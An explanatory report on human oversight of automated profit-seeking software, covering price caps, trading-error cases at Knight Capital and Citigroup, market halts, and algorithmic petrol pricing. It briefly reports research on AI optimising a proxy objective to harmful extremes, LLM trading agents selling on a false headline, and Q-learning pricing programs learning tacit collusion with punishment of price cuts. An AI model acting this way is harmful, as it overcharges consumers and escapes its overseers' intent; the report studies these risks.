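# Human oversight of automated profit optimisation: the mechanisms and the evidence that they work

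## What automated profit optimisation is, and where people can intervene

Automated profit optimisation is the use of software to choose a firm's actions so as to raise its profit, or a stand-in for profit such as revenue. The software may set prices, place share orders, make offers to gamblers, refuse insurance claims, or allot work and pay to a platform's drivers. Some systems follow a few fixed rules and others learn from data. Firms have also recently begun to let AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, run entire small shops. Such software usually makes decisions faster, or in far greater numbers, than its owners could by hand, which is much of its appeal but also makes human oversight difficult. Oversight requires that someone can stop or change what the software does, and whether this ability improves outcomes is a separate question.

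### The objective, the actions and the limit

The *objective* of an automated profit optimiser is the quantity it maximises, and its *actions* are the choices open to it. Suppose a shop sells one product, which costs it 2 a unit, and customers buy 100 − 10p units at a price p. Each sale earns p − 2, so the profit is (p − 2)(100 − 10p), or −10p² + 120p − 200. Profit rises with the price until the slope of this curve, 120 − 20p, reaches zero at p = 6. The shop then sells 40 units and earns 160. Its customers also gain, since most of them would have paid more than 6. Economists measure this gain as buyers' surplus, which is the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the actual price, summed over all sales. Demand falls to zero at a price of 10, so the surplus at 6 is the area of a triangle, half of (10 − 6) × 40, which is 80.

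| Price | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Profit and surplus together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | 125 | 275 |
| 6 | 40 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 7 | 30 | 150 | 45 | 195 |

A price cap of 5 therefore costs the shop 10 and gives its customers 45. Profit rises as the price goes from 2 to 6, so under any cap in that range the software charges exactly the cap, which here is 5. Economists say that such a limit *binds*. A cap of 7 would not bind, and the price would stay at 6. An optimiser always goes right up to a binding limit, because stopping short would reduce profit.

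The shop still has an incentive to raise the price once it reaches the cap. At 5 the slope of the profit curve is 20, so raising the cap by 0.1 would add nearly 2 to profit, and the shop would gain from getting round the cap entirely if doing so cost less than 10. If the cap doesn't cover delivery, a compulsory delivery charge of 1 restores the full profit of 160.

Payday loans in Britain once cost as much as 4% a day, according to *High-cost short-term credit*, a page from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) sets out the three parts of the cap that took effect in January 2015: interest and fees of at most 0.8% of the loan per day, default fees of at most £15, and a total cost that never exceeds the sum borrowed. If the cap had covered only the daily rate, a lender could have made up the difference from late fees. The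 FCA saw no widespread attempts to design loans that fell outside the cap's definition, but it saw more firms offering longer loans with several instalments. One would expect that under a daily cap, since a longer loan earns more days of interest.

Changing the objective of the shop's software, or the actions available to it, changes the outcome as much as a cap does. If it maximised revenue instead of profit, it would choose a price of 5 on its own, and the cap would have no effect. If it could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, profit would double to 320 and buyers' surplus would be zero. Buyers' surplus is not part of the objective, and buyers keep some at a price of 6 only because the shop has to charge everyone the same price.

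Two theoretical papers generalise this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that an agent that optimises a proxy for what people value, and can shift resources towards it, eventually drives whatever the proxy omits to its minimum. This theorem would be too strong a guide to a pricing program that controls only one variable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a similar result for very capable agents, but also shows that if an agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, there is some imperfect objective that still improves on the status quo. This is an argument for limiting capabilities, though a regulator cannot use a theorem about idealised agents to decide where to set the limits.

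### Four kinds of checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a point at which a person can stop or change an automated decision. Under *prior approval*, nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. Under *supervision*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. A *limit* is a bound that a person or a rule sets in advance, like the cap of 5. In *later review*, a person re-examines a decision after it has taken effect, usually because somebody complains. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the software's decision with a different one, at any checkpoint.

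Prior approval and supervision differ in what happens when nobody responds, though the difference can look trivial on a screen. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares software that acts only if a person approves with software that acts unless a person vetoes it within a short time. If the person is away, the first does nothing and the second goes ahead. Baum and Laux call the approver a gate and the supervisor a switch. However, an approver who clicks "approve" on everything provides no oversight in their sense, and a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better.

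Baum and Laux treat limits as a different sort of control, because the person sets the range of permitted decisions instead of judging individual ones. They think this may still work where software acts too quickly for anyone to react. However, a limit covers only what its author foresaw, which may not include the delivery charge. Later review depends on the affected person knowing that something went wrong and complaining. The reviewer also has to reopen that person's case, which is separate from reading the logs each month and adjusting the system for the future.

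The usual phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. It comes from the control of machines, where signals run from sensor to actuator and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) contains the objection that decision systems have no such return path, so describing a person as in, on or beside the loop tells the reader very little about who controls what.

Checkpoints that need a person for each decision are expensive, but the people who run AI agents seem to keep them anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% run at most ten steps before someone intervenes.

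### How much a checkpoint catches

The share of bad decisions that a checkpoint stops is roughly the share of all decisions that people review, multiplied by the share of the bad ones they notice among those, multiplied by the share of those they are able and willing to stop. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 500 are bad. Reviewers look at 20% of all decisions, notice half of the bad ones they see, and stop 40% of the ones they notice. The checkpoint therefore stops 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% of the bad decisions, or 20 a month. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that to 40. Letting the existing reviewers stop 80% of the bad decisions they notice would have the same effect, and might add nothing to the wage bill.

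The first share is right only if reviewers pick cases at random. If the software sends them its doubtful cases, the 20% they see might contain 60% of the bad decisions, and the checkpoint would then stop 60. The method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) therefore controls the fraction of errors that escape audit while keeping the number of audits as low as it can. But its model counts every audited error as dealt with, which sets the other two shares at 100%.

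The results in *EduPanel* (2026) fell far short of that. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound ratings. They mostly left their own ratings alone, revising 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Even with no employer pressing them, the experts noticed errors more often than they acted on them. False alarms also matter when bad decisions are rare. At a rate of 10%, the reviewers in the invented example would question 190 sound decisions along with the 50 bad ones, and a manager who saw those figures might well ask them to question fewer.

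One reason people miss a machine's errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms significantly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. It also describes cases where reviewers had little practical freedom to intervene. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

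Willingness is the hardest of these to secure where the objective is profit, because the reviewer usually works for the firm that gains. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, which the EDPS also reports. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The measure is therefore ambiguous, because a "bad" decision may be one that wrongs a customer or one that loses money. A reviewer who reliably stops money-losing decisions can leave customers worse off than they would be with no reviewer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a checkpoint that catches a few grave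 errors may be worth more than one that catches many small ones, even though it scores lower on a simple count.

The first share shrinks as volume grows. In the model in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), coverage is the reviewers' available time divided by the time a proper review of everything would take. If the invented system doubles its output to 20,000 decisions while the reviewers still get through 2,000, coverage halves to 10%. The reviewers still stop 20 bad decisions a month, so their own records look the same, but the number of bad decisions that go through rises from 480 to 980.

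The shares multiply, so a drop in one does as much damage as an equal drop in another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food aid payments, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. If reviewers rely only on the AI's flags, 17 jurisdictions meet the error target when the flagging rate drops to 60%, and the same number meet it when the correction rate drops to 60% instead.

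### Three constraints from outside the firm

*Regulation* comes from legislatures and the agencies they empower. Parliament required the FCA to cap the cost of payday loans, and the FCA can investigate lenders, act against them and make them repay customers. If a firm considers only money, whether it follows a rule depends on what a breach costs. In the shop, charging 6 under a cap of 5 earns an extra 10. If the fine is 50 and the authorities catch one breach in ten, a breach costs 5 on average, so the firm makes more by breaking the rule.

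*Licensing* means that a firm needs a permit to carry on an activity. The permit has conditions, and the licensing authority can withdraw it, so the firm could lose the business itself. A one-in-ten chance of forfeiting even a single period's profit of 150 costs the shop 15 on average, more than the 10 it would gain by overcharging. Licensing also works before any harm occurs, because applicants have to show that they are fit to trade. Payday lenders had to do this with the FCA, and some of their applications failed. The threat of withdrawal depends on the authority's readiness to carry it out, and closing a large firm also hurts its customers and staff.

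*Social consent* is acceptance by the people the system affects, including customers, workers and voters. They can withdraw it without proving a breach. Customers may go elsewhere, the firm's reputation may suffer, or politicians may take up the complaint and bring in regulation. If customers thought a price of 6 was unfair and more than one in sixteen left for good, the shop would earn less than it does at 5. But people can withdraw consent only from what they know about, and customers with no alternative have little power to withdraw it.

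### What counts as evidence

A constraint worked if things would have gone worse without it, which nobody can observe directly. What Works Growth's *Understanding impact evaluation* (2024) therefore uses comparison to test cause. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that assign the measure at random, because the measure is then the only systematic difference between the groups. The British government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* also ranks random allocation highest. Experimental results may still not carry over to a workplace. The experts in EduPanel, for example, had no sales target.

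The next kind of evidence is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. If prices rise by 8% where a new law applies and by 11% in similar places without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, provided prices would otherwise have moved alike in both. Without a control group, the estimate is much less reliable. The FCA found in 2017 that borrowers were paying less and defaulting less often than before the cap, and it judged its measures a success. But it said it had not tried to separate the cap's effect from that of its other rules, which included limits on refinancing. The market had also shrunk sharply during 2014, before the cap took effect, though lenders already knew it was coming. The cap surely lowered the price of the most expensive loans, since nobody could lawfully charge more than 0.8% a day, but it is much less clear how much it contributed to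 the fall in defaults.

An enforcement record, such as a list of fines or withdrawn licences, is weaker still. It proves that somebody applies the rule, but it omits undetected breaches, and a rising number of fines can mean more breaches or more inspectors. A single incident is the weakest evidence of how well a mechanism works in general, but it can refute a claim that something cannot happen, and an account of how a safeguard failed once may help its designers more than an average would.

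Nine kinds of business test these mechanisms. Automated share trading relies on limits and on supervision with an off-switch. Rival petrol stations that use pricing algorithms test whether competition still holds prices down. Prior approval comes from landlords, who approve rents that software recommends, and from doctors, who sign off automated denials of health claims. Personalised prices in shops and airlines test disclosure laws and social consent, ride-hailing tests later review of drivers' pay and dismissal, and online gambling tests licensing. For scam advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, the firm's own managers set the limits. AI agents that run shops test supervision and limits when software is in charge of a whole business.

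## Automated share trading: order limits, off-switches and trading halts

Conditions for human oversight are favourable in share trading, because the firm that runs the software usually loses money when it goes wrong, so the person at the screen has good reason to stop it. Trading software includes investment algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, and execution algorithms, which carry out a choice already made. Execution algorithms are designed to get a good average price, often by splitting a large order into many small ones to disturb the price less. The errors at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both went through execution software while people at the firms were watching.

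### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, investigated what the router did on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it sending child orders once the parent was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

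In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

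Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived. After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion in 74 companies. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

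Senior staff noticed early that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for such an event, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers started to run Power Peg too.

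Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $102 million if someone had taken ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and disconnect the router. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. Even a $200 million limit, if connected, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. The real losses surely built up less evenly than this, but $14 million is so far below $102 million that the comparison holds even if these estimates are well off. Knight also knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading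 groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders bought or sold at distorted prices. This effect on others is the main argument for regulating such errors, even though the firm that makes them already loses money.

### Rules on limits, testing, off-switches and people

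When Knight failed, a rule meant to prevent such failures was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, most of which applied from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set financial threshold, if its price or size suggests an error, or if it is a duplicate. The SEC's staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a person may do these checks only if the order is handled by hand throughout, for example by writing a telephoned order on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks before it must be automatic, and a person's approval can't replace them.

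The rule lets each firm set its own limit, but the firm must be able to justify it. The firm must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance department mostly listed the firm's existing controls and concluded that it met the rule, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded with fixes for that particular fault. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which fell short of what the rule required. The wording was a drafting mistake that he did not notice.

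Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the $460 million that the error cost Knight, so it can hardly have added much to the incentive to avoid another one. But the risk of such a loss had not led Knight to connect its limit to its router either, presumably because nobody there had imagined it. A rule can help prevent this sort of failure by making firms check for problems they would not otherwise think of, provided that somebody reviews the substance of the check.

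The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. Before release, the firm must set limits on the value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm may take, and the number of shares and exchanges it may trade on. Every year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

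One requirement fits the Power Peg case closely. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. In Baum and Laux's terms, that staff member is a gate. The standard also requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds.

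The off-switch, which the standard calls "kill functionality", is the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's waiting orders at once. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, confirmed in *Kill functionality* (2017) that this covers every exchange the firm trades on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a similar switch, which they can use when, for instance, their order book contains erroneous duplicates. The switch cannot undo completed trades, and shutting down the algorithm that sends the orders is a separate step. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little while the router went on sending new ones. Somebody also has to decide to use the switch, and Knight's staff spent those 45 minutes trying to repair the router instead.

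American rules also license some of the people who build trading software. FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC, set out the requirement in *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016). Since 30 January 2017, anyone at a broker who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm has had to pass an exam and register as a securities trader, as has anyone who supervises that work from day to day. The software itself doesn't need a permit, and junior programmers who work under a registered developer don't have to register. If a broker buys a finished algorithm, only the person who monitors it has to register, unless the broker's own staff significantly modify it. Integrating an algorithm into the firm's systems doesn't require registration either, so the technician who missed Knight's eighth server would probably not have had to take the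 exam. Registration makes it clear who is responsible for an algorithm's design, but it seems less likely to catch an installation error.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit of the index was worth over $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 separate stock orders. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the field the trader used to check the order multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system had substituted minus one. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

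Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The mistaken order set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, attributes 65 of these to hard blocks and the rest to soft ones. The trader dismissed every soft warning without scrolling down. A final window then showed the total value of what was left of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began to sell the shares on a schedule that would have taken the rest of the day.

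| Stage | Who or what acted | Value stopped | Value still in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248bn | $196bn |
| 711 warnings and a final confirmation | The trader | None | $196bn |
| Entry to the algorithm | Automatic checks, for example for missing data | $7bn | $189bn |
| First minutes of selling | Automatic suspensions of single orders | $163bn | About $25bn unsold |
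| Cancellation after 14 minutes | The trader | About $25bn | None, with $1.4bn already sold |

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. The loss would surely have been larger if the algorithm had sent its orders as fast as Knight's router did. The slow selling schedule therefore also worked as a safeguard, though Citigroup had chosen it to get a good price.

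A soft block is a form of prior approval in which the approver is the person who has just made the mistake. The trader saw only 18 of the 711 lines of warnings (2.5%) and had just checked a figure that seemed to confirm the order. Unwillingness to stop the order is an unlikely explanation, since nobody at the firm gained from the error.

Supervision by other people also failed. The team that normally watched internal orders was on leave, and a desk that usually monitored clients' trades was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders in six seconds and escalated none of them. As the market fell, its staff called around the firm and read the newswires to find out why. A separate risk team used a system that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its staff emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The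 trader found the mistake at 9:07, more than ten minutes after placing the order, when a risk screen showed a fast-growing negative position instead of a large positive one.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all this, but Citigroup had not installed one in London. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit there was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the size of the mistaken order. London did have a hard block on each individual stock, but it was set at a very loose $2 billion. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error.

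The British authorities had grounds to act earlier. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In June of that year Citigroup's own auditors tested 19 controls on its sales and trading in these products, 16 of them manual and three automatic. Within 11 days of the error, Citigroup had added the basket limit, cut the single-stock limit to $250 million and put the price control back to 5%. Two years later the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, which together exceeded the trading loss. The fines can't have prompted the quick repairs, although the regulators' attention may well have.

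### Market-wide halts

Exchanges also set limits on the market as a whole, known as circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The pauses are meant to give investors time to take in the news and raise money. The 7% halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall 13% on any of those days, which is consistent with pauses calming the market, but nobody knows where prices would have gone without them. On 16 March the index still closed 12% down.

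China's scheme for halting share trading lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. On both days, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Anyone who wanted to sell had to do so before the index reached the 7% threshold, which gave them a reason to hurry. However, Chinese shares kept falling that month after the scheme was suspended, so the halts were probably not the only cause.

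*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models how an approaching trading halt could speed up selling. In the model, more optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares. They need to be able to sell when prices fall, and a halt prevents that, so they reduce their holdings before it arrives. Pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price. The possibility of a halt therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and as the market nears the threshold it becomes more likely to hit it than it would be without a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. The model shows that the effect can occur, but four American halts in one month are too few to measure its size. The effect depends on investors seeing the halt coming and selling early. A limit inside a broker's router doesn't have this drawback, because a router does not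 sell faster when it nears its limit.

### Controls in 2025 and 2026, and AI trading agents

Fifteen years after the SEC adopted the market access rule, some firms still set their trading limits badly. FINRA publishes the results of its broker examinations each year, most recently in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, lists firms that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds for their pre-trade checks and did not document why the thresholds were reasonable. A threshold set far too high has the same weakness as Citigroup's $2 billion block. Examination findings show that such firms exist but not how common they are.

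Trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read news and decide on trades by themselves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assessed 15 academic designs for such agents. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs came with published code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position once it has lost a set amount) outside the model. Firms that trade by algorithm on European exchanges must already have comparable controls, and American brokers must have automatic limits on their orders.

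These designs are research prototypes, and none of the published code could place an order by itself. An agent that traded on a US exchange would have to go through a broker and would be subject to the broker's limits. But a broker's limit on each customer does not stop many customers from selling at the same moment. Wang and Saxena tested this risk in a simulated market. They first gave three language models a false headline about a share, and all three sold their entire holding. They then added agents that behaved the same way to the simulation. With 400 of these agents, a single false headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, the size of one in American markets in 2010, to 17.3%.

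The simulation also included the pause that American exchanges apply to an individual share when its price moves too far too fast. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline. An automatic order freeze that bypassed the model, and hard loss limits outside it, removed both the headline crash and the extra fall. This result held across 15 variations of the set-up, but in the researchers' market every agent behaved like one of three models. Real investors are more varied, and some would buy when the price fell. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the pause can miss this kind of crash than of how likely the crash is. Proposals to apply market halts to AI agents in other kinds of trade would have to address the same weakness.

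### Why limits did better than attention

The Citigroup case is unusually informative because every safeguard faced the same order, so their results can be compared directly. But Knight and Citigroup are known for their failures. Regulators seldom publish findings about orders that a limit blocks completely or that an alert trader cancels in time. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence of why limits did better here than of how often they do.

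Speed explains part of the difference between these safeguards, as the Knight figures show. But Citigroup's trader had ample time to read the warnings before any shares were sold, and still let the order through. The larger difference seems to be how much judgment each safeguard required. A limit only compares an order with a number. The people at Knight saw the position growing and then had to decide whether it was an error, what had caused it and whether to disconnect a system that customers relied on. They tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the router, and losses grew while it kept running. An automatic stop would have let them look for the faulty server after the router had stopped trading.

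Limits also suit this industry because a false alarm does little harm. If a hard block stops a genuine order, the trader loses some time and gets the limit raised, which the European rules allow as long as the risk team verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. The mistakes were also so much larger than normal orders that a crude threshold would have caught them without interfering with ordinary trades.

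People still have to choose the thresholds and keep them up to date, and both firms did this badly. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to anything, and Citigroup extended its New York basket limit to London only after nine years and a $48 million loss. Setting a limit is at least easier than watching a screen, because the person doing it can take a week and ask a colleague to check. But even the New York basket limit would have let through a $58 million sale of the wrong shares if the trader had typed the right amount and picked the wrong index.

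## Petrol stations: prices set by competing algorithms

Petrol station staff have little reason to override software that keeps prices high, because it makes the station money, whereas staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup had a strong reason to stop their trading software when it went wrong, because it was losing money. Drivers rely instead on being able to buy from another station nearby. That protection weakens if the other station also uses software and the two programs learn not to undercut each other.

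### Margins at German stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the data to apps and navigation systems. This helps drivers find cheap petrol but also lets each station's software track rivals' prices. Software that learns from data how to set prices became widely available to German stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges and the wholesale price.

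Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from how their prices moved. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in an article with the same main title. It uses four markers: how many times a day a station changes its price, how fast it responds to rivals, how strongly it reacts to changes in the oil price, and how strongly it reacts to changes in the local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to advertise the software.

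Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. For example, a capable manager might both buy the software and run the station better. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other connection with its margin. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. However, a brand might introduce the software together with another change, such as a new national pricing policy, and the estimate would then include the effect of both.

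Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor had no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted, but there was no measured increase if only some did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have raised a monopolist's margins. Errors in identifying adopters are likely, but they would probably blur the differences between these groups rather than create them.

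Where all the stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In a draft of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm, but they could not observe which program each station used. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software many German stations adopted. If two neighbours had the same supplier, they may have coordinated through it, which is the allegation in the litigation over apartment rents.

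### How software can learn high prices

Suppose that two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €500 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents, attracts 2,000 litres a day from the other and earns €560 a day. Once the other station matches the cut, both sell 5,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earn €400. The first station gains €60 from the cut if its rival takes a day to match it, but only about 21 cents if the rival's software matches it in five minutes. A pricing program that has tried this often enough will stop cutting, even if its designers gave it no information about the other station.

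Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs really learn this. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of values. Each row of the table is a situation, or *state*, and each column is an action. Here the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period, and the action is the firm's next price. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that state, with later profits counting for less. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

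Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest value in the new state's row. The discount factor δ, usually 0.95 in the experiment, sets how much future profit counts. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main run, sets how much the new information counts. For example, if a cell holds 5, the price earns 0.3, and the highest value in the new state's row is 5.2, the new information is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24. The cell then becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036.

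At first the programs choose prices at random. They gradually do so less often, and otherwise pick the price with the highest value in the current row. The market contains two firms with equal costs and slightly different products. When a firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others buy nothing. Calvano and colleagues gave the programs no information about this market, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

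To measure the outcome, the researchers used an index of how far profits rise from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when neither can gain by changing its price alone, and monopoly profit is what each earns when the two maximise their joint profit. In the experiment's market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of 0.223 per period. The monopoly price is about 1.92 and gives each firm 0.337. If each firm earns 0.320, the index is (0.320 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 ÷ 0.114, or about 85%.

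The main run of 1,000 sessions had the same average result. The index was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and experimentation rates. It fell to 64% with three firms in the market and 56% with four.

High profits alone do not prove collusion. Economists define collusion as firms keeping prices high because their rivals would respond to a cut. To test for this, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched the other. When both had settled on 1.78, for example, each earned about 0.32. A cut to 1.58 raised the cutter's profit to about 0.35 for one period. The rival then dropped its price by 13%, to about 1.54, and the cutter's profit fell to about 0.25. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cutter lost 3–4% of its discounted profit overall, and in the main run more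 than 95% of price cuts were unprofitable.

Economists call this response a *punishment*, though the program only looks up the price with the highest value in its table. A punishment reduces future profits, so it should have less effect on programs that give those profits little weight. In a further test that supports this interpretation, the researchers lowered that weight, δ, to 0.35 and the index fell to 16%. An index of up to 12% could arise simply because the 15 permitted prices do not include the exact competitive price.

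### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

The programs learn slowly: with mid-range settings they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm can train its program in a simulation first. But training against one opponent transfers badly to another. When they paired programs that had each learned with a different partner, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. The one-year delay in Germany fits this account, although much else can change in a local market within a year.

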